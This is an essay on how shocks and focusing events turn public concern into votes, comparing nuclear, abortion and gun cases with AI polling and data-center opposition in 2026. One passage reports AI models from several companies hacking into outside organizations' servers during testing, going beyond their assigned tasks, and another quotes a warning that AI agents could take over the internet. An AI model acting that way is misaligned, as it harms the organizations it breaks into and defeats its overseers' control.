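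By 1982 energy had dropped off the public agenda, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. But in 1999 half of Americans still thought a serious accident at a US plant was likely, the same share as ten years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

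The campaign for a nuclear freeze became a mass movement without an accident to set it off. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Relations between the two countries were already deteriorating, and some officials in Ronald Reagan's new administration talked about surviving a nuclear war. Churches, doctors' groups and town meetings took up the appeal. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that autumn a freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

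The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October. Three weeks later, ABC broadcast *The Day After* to about 100 million people. The film therefore can't have created the freeze movement, and it came too late to affect the main votes in Congress. Fiske's review found that it hardly changed opinions on arms control, perhaps because most Americans already supported a freeze. The film included no call to action, and straight afterwards ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who defended the administration's policy.

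In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze. Many people must have voted for a freeze in 1982 and for its best-known opponent two years later. They could do both because voters in a referendum consider one issue by itself, as in a rating question, while voters in an election have to weigh issues against each other. Reagan did become more interested in arms control, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed, since the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted a deal.

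### Fukushima: one accident, different decisions

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Every government learned of the accident at about the same time, so differences in how they reacted must have come mostly from conditions in each country.

Among the large nuclear countries, Germany reacted most strongly to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's reactors months earlier, but within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut down. On 27 March the Greens won 24% of the vote in the state of Baden-Württemberg, twice their previous share, and went on to lead a state government for the first time. In June the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April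 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

By 2011, German campaigners had spent nearly 40 years preparing for such a moment. A German interviewed by Clean Energy Wire recalls that the anti-nuclear movement was already so strong during the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 that people had sources of information besides the government, and some measured radiation with their own Geiger counters. The Greens grew out of that movement and, as part of an earlier government, helped pass a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, so ministers in 2011 had a tested plan to return to.

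American opinion hardly moved after the Fukushima accident. Gallup found 57% in favor of nuclear energy just before it and 57% a year later. In February 2012, US regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia. France and Britain also kept their nuclear programs. In Japan, most reactors stood idle for years, yet in December 2012 voters gave a large majority to the Liberal Democratic Party, which was friendlier to nuclear power than its main rivals.

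France had shown the same pattern after Three Mile Island. More than 75% of the French thought that a similar accident could happen there and that nobody would tell them the truth about it. Yet 45% wanted to continue the nuclear program and 37% didn't, according to Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. It also reports that few people expected to influence the central government. In Sweden, by contrast, the Center Party had opposed nuclear power and made it an election issue in 1976.

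*The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, by Koopmans and Duyvendak, compared protests in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland after Chernobyl. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, which draws on their work, reports that the size of a country's public reaction was unrelated to how much the radiation affected it. Other researchers have found reactions roughly in proportion to exposure, so the question is not settled. The claim that political allies mattered has better support, since public support for nuclear power was similar across these countries and the French movement had no party behind it.

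### When a loss becomes real

Concern can also become political when people lose something they had taken for granted. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion since 1973. Opinion on abortion itself barely changed. In Pew Research Center surveys, 61% of Americans said it should be legal in all or most cases in March 2022, and 62% did shortly after the ruling. But the share of voters who called abortion very important to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August, and among Democrats from 46% to 71%.

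In Wlezien's terms, abortion may have been an important issue to voters all along, but a small problem while the right seemed safe. The ruling suddenly made it a large problem. That August, 59% of voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. In November, 27% of voters told exit pollsters that abortion mattered most to their vote, second only to inflation.

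AI shows a hint of the same pattern. The Argument found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two that have already had the most contact with AI.

Visible harm is not always enough to bring political action, though. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, and senators from both parties had a bill ready. The following April it got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, quotes Kingdon as writing that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". Supporters of gun control waited until June 2022, when Congress passed a modest law after another school massacre.

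### What the successes had in common

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain why some shocks lead to action. "Elites divided" means leading politicians or experts openly disagreed about what to do.

| Case | Visible harm | Culprit | Simple demand | Movement beforehand | Elites divided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara and Earth Day | Yes | Union Oil | Fairly | Local groups | Little | Major laws, new agency |
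| Three Mile Island | Hardly any | Plant's operator | Several competing ones | Yes | Yes | Tighter rules |
| Nuclear freeze | None | Both superpowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ballot wins, no freeze |
| Fukushima, in Germany | Abroad | Nuclear industry | Yes | Very strong | Yes | Nuclear exit |
| Fukushima, in the US | Abroad | None at home | No | Weak by then | Little | Safety upgrades |
| End of *Roe* | Yes | The court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wins in state votes |
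| Newtown | Yes | Gunman | Yes | Weaker than its opponents | Yes | No federal law |

The clearest difference between these cases is whether an organized group could reward or punish the politicians who would decide. German campaigners had a party that was taking Merkel's voters. After Newtown, the group that senators feared most was the gun lobby. In Kansas, the legislature could not amend the state constitution without a referendum, so abortion-rights campaigners only had to persuade voters. Visible harm and a nameable culprit matter less than we might expect. The freeze campaign won ballot measures without visible harm, while Newtown had more of it than almost any other case, as well as a culprit for people to be angry with.

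Disagreement among elites can help or hinder political action. It shows the public that a policy is open to challenge and gives worried voters a side to choose, which French voters lacked. But it also gives opponents the votes to block a law. In 1970 Democrats and Republicans competed to look greener, and Congress acted faster than in any of the cases where the parties were divided.

Seven cases are too few to show which feature matters most, because five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. Judgments such as "fairly simple" are also vague enough that we could fit them to the outcome.

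### The shocks that nobody remembers

A bigger problem is that people choose cases like these from memory, and they remember the shocks that changed something and forget most of the others. Cairney and Zahariadis note that many opportunities for major change arise, but most pass before anyone uses them.

Suppose a country has 100 shocks over several decades and ten of them lead to major laws. Historians write about all ten but only five of the other 90. Someone who reads these histories sees ten major laws from 15 shocks and concludes that two in three shocks lead to one, when the real rate is one in ten. The reader may also notice that all ten shocks that led to laws had heavy television coverage, without learning that 60 of the others did too.

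The United States had several nuclear accidents before Three Mile Island, some of them fatal, but none attracted nearly as much attention. In June 1969 the polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland and became a national symbol. It had burned many times before, and a 1952 fire did far more damage without becoming a national story. By 1969 people already worried about pollution, which made a small fire newsworthy. So focusing events can result from public concern as well as create it, and looking only at the famous ones makes them seem more powerful than they are.

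Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing a type of event first and then studying every case, whether or not political action followed. Birkland came closer to this in *After Disaster* (1997), which examines the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and includes failures as well as successes. In a 1998 article, he concluded that what happens after an event depends strongly on how well the groups around the issue are organized.

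### A warning has to be survivable

Nobody can learn from human extinction afterwards, so any event that turns fear of it into policy has to be a smaller harm or a near miss. That limits what a country can gain by waiting for such an event. Suppose half of the possible routes to extinction include a smaller, visible disaster early enough to act on, and one in five such disasters leads to a law that works. A country that waits for a disaster would then avoid extinction in only one case in ten. If each of those routes included three separate disasters, and each gave politicians a fresh chance to act, the figure would rise to about one in four (0.5 × (1 − 0.8³)). These numbers are invented, but waiting looks like a poor strategy under most plausible ones.

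A smaller harm can also reassure people. After Three Mile Island, some Americans concluded that only luck had prevented a catastrophe, while others pointed out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt. The share of Americans who thought nuclear plants were at least somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%. Bisconti Research reports that confidence in the safety of American plants also increased after Chernobyl. People who already feared AI would probably see a contained accident as proof of the danger, while others might see it as proof that the safeguards work.

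Voters sometimes act without waiting for a disaster. Kirchhof recounts that Austria had finished building its first nuclear power plant when it held a referendum on whether to start it, and that the reactor never went into operation. The vote took place in November 1978, almost five months before the Three Mile Island accident, and 50.5% voted against.

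## Did the events of 2026 turn concern about AI into votes?

In July 2026 AI companies began to disclose incidents that could have served as a warning without being catastrophic. OpenAI said that a combination of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing, and in early August Meta described a similar case. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but that the models had still gone beyond their assigned tasks.

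Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, so the year tested whether alarming news about AI can change what people vote on. Polls from September and October suggest that it mostly didn't, although data centers became an electoral problem for politicians. These polls recorded what people intended before the election, so they can't show whether AI changed any result.

### A resignation and its audience

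On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

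Coxon's post got more than 100 million views on X within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with posts about earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. Both men made much the same argument as Coxon. Coxon's post had fewer readers than views, because one person can view a post several times, but Lichtenberg counts each view as a separate account.

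One explanation he offers is timing. Data centers weren't yet a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, but by September 2026 many Americans were already angry at the industry. Another explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. The July incidents probably also helped by giving people a recent example of what he was talking about.

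Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who wants America to beat China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed, Axios reported. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed a proposal for an AI kill switch. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. President Donald Trump opposed slowing down, saying it would give China an advantage.

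The incidents had only some of the features of a focusing event. They were sudden and millions of people noticed them, but the hacked organizations were the only known victims, and television had no images of damage comparable to a beach covered in oil after a spill. The companies also learned of the incidents first, so they could prepare an explanation before telling the public.

### Did concern rise?

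After the resignation, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans in late September were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a YouGov poll at the start of April, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race. The 28-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much concern rose in those six months, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

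Differences between the two polls' questions could explain most of that jump. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18% chose it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding people without an opinion, 54.9% were concerned in April and 74.5% in September, which cuts the difference to just under 20 points. YouGov also asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which someone can worry about while being fairly confident that humanity will survive. The rest of the jump may be a real increase in concern, but nobody can tell how large it is.

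Only a repeated question can show a change, and there are few of these:

- Quinnipiac asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, which the pollsters describe as little changed.
- YouGov's question about AI ending humanity shows the 19-point rise among liberals since 2023, and almost no change among conservatives.
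- A poll by the Associated Press, the research group NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year, as PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports. The level was already high in 2025, when 72% were at least somewhat concerned, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*.

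The Quinnipiac comparison covers the right months but measures concern about harm in daily life, and people could come to think a catastrophe much more likely without seeing AI as more harmful day to day. The YouGov comparison is about catastrophe but starts in 2023, so some of the rise may have come before September. If liberals are a little over a quarter of adults and nobody else's view changed, a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national figure. The environmental poll came out eight days after Coxon's post, and pollsters probably did much of the interviewing before the post.

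Other September polls show high concern, but not how much of it was new. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of the resignation. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

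The 17% is hard to take literally. If it were literal, one adult in six would be more pessimistic than nearly all AI researchers, and people who were nearly certain of extinction would have little reason to pay into a pension. One possible explanation is the word "could", since a person can be almost certain that something is possible without thinking it likely. Many of these people were probably also expressing alarm or hostility in a week when the subject was getting heavy attention.

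When the same poll asked people to choose, 48% said AI was good enough and companies should pause development, while 31% wanted it to continue. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, at least 15% of respondents saw that risk but did not choose a pause. They make up nearly a quarter of those who saw the risk. Perhaps they thought a pause wouldn't work or that China would overtake the United States. They may also have answered the question about risk without connecting it to the one about a pause.

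CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, slowing down was also the most popular, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But when Quinnipiac asked, three weeks after Coxon's post, which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose AI agents doing so autonomously, the danger Coxon had described.

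Democrats were also more concerned than Republicans. In a YouGov poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Politico poll found a narrower gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. The two polls asked different questions, but the results are consistent with the parties disagreeing more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists.

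Worry was growing in Britain too, according to YouGov, so the trend can't be due only to American party politics or an approaching American election.

None of these polls can show whether the concern lasted, because the interviews took place within three weeks of the resignation, when we would expect concern to be highest. Americans were thinking less about nuclear war within several weeks of *The Day After*, and supporters of nuclear power regained half of their lost lead within nine months of Three Mile Island. If concern about AI followed either pattern, some of it would have faded by late November. A pollster could check by asking the Quinnipiac and Politico questions again in the same words.

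### Where AI came among voters' priorities

Before the summer's events, AI ranked near the bottom in every poll that asked voters to choose among issues. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts called AI the most important issue for Congress. In July, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they would most like their local candidates to talk about. The economy was named by 29% and Trump by 4%, but AI was not among the issues named by at least 4%.

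AI seemed to have become much more important to voters by October. In June, 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed it among their top two issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote.

The October question didn't limit people to two issues, though. The figures for the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%), the war with Iran (64%) and AI add up to 337%, so the average person named at least 3.4 issues. That makes the question much more like a set of ratings than a ranking. The results also closely match those of a Pew survey that asked voters how important issues were to them. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84%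 of voters called the economy very important to their vote and 68% said the same of health care, both within a point of the AP-NORC figures.

In November 2025, 35% of voters called global warming very important to their vote, but only 1% chose it as their most important issue. AI's 35% therefore doesn't show whether the share of voters ranking it among their top two issues had barely changed since June or had doubled.

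Polls would easily detect a doubling in the share of voters who choose AI. If 4% of 1,000 voters chose it in one poll and 8% of another 1,000 did in the next, the difference would be nearly four times its standard error. But 92% of voters would still have chosen only other issues, and AI would remain far below the cost of living. The best test would be to repeat a question that forces a choice between issues, such as the one from Echelon Insights, or to check whether more people name AI in response to Gallup's open question.

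AI also faced unusually strong competition for voters' attention, both from other issues and from Trump. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey. Kiley and colleagues found that 44% of voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 19% as a vote for him. *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change, AP-NORC poll finds* (PBS News, 2026) describes similar discontent. On Wlezien's account, a war and rising prices could keep AI off the list of top problems even if people had come to care about it much more.

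### No obvious party to vote for

Voters who wanted to choose a candidate based on AI policy had trouble doing so. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. If that preference had decided votes, such candidates would have won almost everywhere. But voters have many preferences, and this one can guide a vote only when the candidates differ on AI and the voter knows how.

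Polls disagreed even about which party people trusted on AI.

| Poll | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, late September, voters | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, adults | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, adults | 26% | 19% | 49% |

The AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and the figures in the last row come from ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). A fourth poll, by The New York Times and Siena, gave Republicans a small lead, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026).

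Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from the answers they offered. Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer that there was no difference between the parties, and only 13% did. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos offered "neither", 49% chose it, the highest share for any of the poll's 13 issues, ahead of corruption at 41%. In Quinnipiac's poll, the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was almost the same as their 12-point lead on who should control the House. Some people who had no view of either party's AI policy may have named the party they already preferred.

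Trump's ratings fit this interpretation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. In AP-NORC's October survey, 64% disapproved of his performance overall. Some people have specific complaints. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the reporters that he was letting companies "do whatever they want". But a president this unpopular would probably get a similar rating on AI from voters who had never thought about his AI policies.

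Even people who sincerely believe AI could cause a catastrophe have good reason to vote on something else when they have no clear choice on AI. Party leaders could have offered voters a choice, since Trump opposed slowing down and about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. But voters had little to choose between on the aim itself, because Cruz and Murphy were both calling for action and Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave human control high priority.

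Coxon also resigned only eight weeks before the election, when nearly every state had already held its primaries, so newly worried voters couldn't choose different candidates. New concern can affect votes even sooner than that. Kansas voted on abortion less than six weeks after the end of *Roe v. Wade*, and the new concern showed clearly because people were voting on abortion itself, whereas there was no national vote on AI.

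Organized groups were also weak, at least at street protests. A photograph published by Ortutay and Sanders shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph can't establish the size of a movement, but up to a million people marched in the same city for a nuclear freeze in 1982.

Campaign money arrived long before the September warnings. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs stricter rules. These donations show that the companies cared a great deal about politicians' views on AI, but the money came too early to be a response to the events of the summer.

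### Data centers as a comparison

Public opinion on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, changed faster and had clearer effects. Early in the year Americans were evenly split between support, opposition and no firm view. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion turned in February and March 2026, when a majority opposed data centers for the first time. That was months before anyone disclosed a rogue agent, so fear of extinction can't have started the shift.

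By September, Gallup and YouGov had found that at least 71% of respondents opposed a data center in their area, a larger share than opposed a nuclear plant. Quinnipiac found 72% against and 21% in favor. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

Opposition to data centers also affected how voters saw politicians. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. Among Democratic voters, 75% dislike these officials. Among Republicans, 44% dislike them and 14% like them. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

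People who dislike an official may still vote for them, especially Republicans whose alternative is a Democrat. But politicians acted as if they might lose votes. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry. Over the summer, facing re-election in November, both moved to pause or restrict new data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, though some of the delayed ones may still go ahead.

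A few officials had lost their seats before 2026. By the end of 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, had removed town councillors who backed an Amazon data center. In November 2025, Georgians replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign that focused on rising bills and often mentioned data centers. Long-delayed nuclear reactors approved in 2012 had also raised bills in Georgia, so data centers were only part of the reason for the result.

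The expected value of a vote helps explain why people act on data centers. To a selfish voter in a presidential race, a vote for a one-point cut in the risk of extinction was worth about one cent. Suppose instead that a data center would cost a household $5,000 in higher bills and lost house value. If the town council election has a few thousand voters and a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decided by one vote, that vote is worth $2.50, or 250 times as much. The voter also knows who makes the decision and what they should do, and can often tell them in person at a meeting.

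### Do everyday harms mobilize people better?

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted something like this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about extinction did worst in their tests, so they argued that talking about everyday harms is a better way to move people to act.

The contrast with data centers supports them. People blocked projects and punished officials over bills, noise and land, while the most widely seen extinction warning so far had no comparable effect on how voters ranked AI. When reporters asked people in October to explain their worries about AI, everyday concerns were still prominent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his first concern was losing jobs, including his own, to lines of self-driving trucks running day and night.

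Data centers are more concrete than extinction, but they also depend on local decisions. A county board can refuse a data center's building permit but has no such power over superintelligence. Deepfakes and job losses help separate the two explanations, because they are concrete harms with no local decision to influence. Far more Americans were very concerned about them in April than about extinction, but neither produced a wave of local campaigns like the one against data centers. This suggests that whether a local body can block a harm matters at least as much as how concrete the harm is.

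The response to Coxon also counts against the strongest version of the paper's claim. The paper seems right about what gets people to act, but too pessimistic about what can get their attention. Extinction messages may do worst when researchers show them to a panel, but an insider's extinction warning reached an enormous audience and got the attention of senators from both parties within two days. Who gives the warning may matter as much as what it says, since Coxon gave up his shares and a senior colleague backed him. Climate research similarly found that frightening material made people more willing to share information but not to do more work for the cause.

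The two kinds of worry may also strengthen each other. If Lichtenberg is right, anger over data centers made the audience more receptive to Coxon. Campaigners against AI extinction risk could use that anger by supporting local opposition, which would slow the supply of computing power a little. But a company can settle a local dispute by paying for its own electricity or building somewhere else, and many of the protesters would then have what they wanted.

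### Did AI become more important, or did concern stay separate from votes?

AI may have come to matter more to voters by the autumn, but from such a low base that it still looked unimportant next to prices and a war. Or people may have become more alarmed when asked about AI but still voted on other issues, as they do with climate change.

Some evidence suggests that AI became more important to voters. It had already climbed faster than any other issue in Blue Rose Research's rankings before the agent incidents, and politicians of both parties started to talk about extinction. An increase of two or three points would hardly show up in ranking questions, but it would still be several million voters. However, answers to the one question that Quinnipiac repeated over the relevant months barely changed, and the 35% in October came from a survey that let people name as many issues as they liked.

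The second reading explains more of the polling with fewer assumptions, but it doesn't have to mean that the concern was insincere. Nearly half of adults trusted neither party on AI, and people with no side to choose will vote on something else, however frightened they are. If the lack of a side to choose is the main obstacle, concern should start to affect votes once candidates clearly disagree about AI, even if few people rank AI as their top issue. Suppose 4% of voters decide on AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If three-quarters of them back the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate gains two points on the opponent, enough to win a close race.

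Researchers could use the November results to test whether concern about AI changed votes. They could compare districts where the candidates publicly disagreed about AI rules with similar districts where the candidates didn't, and see whether the stricter candidates did better than their party's usual vote would predict. They would need to exclude places with a disputed data center, or count them separately, because votes against higher electricity bills could otherwise be mistaken for votes motivated by fear of extinction.
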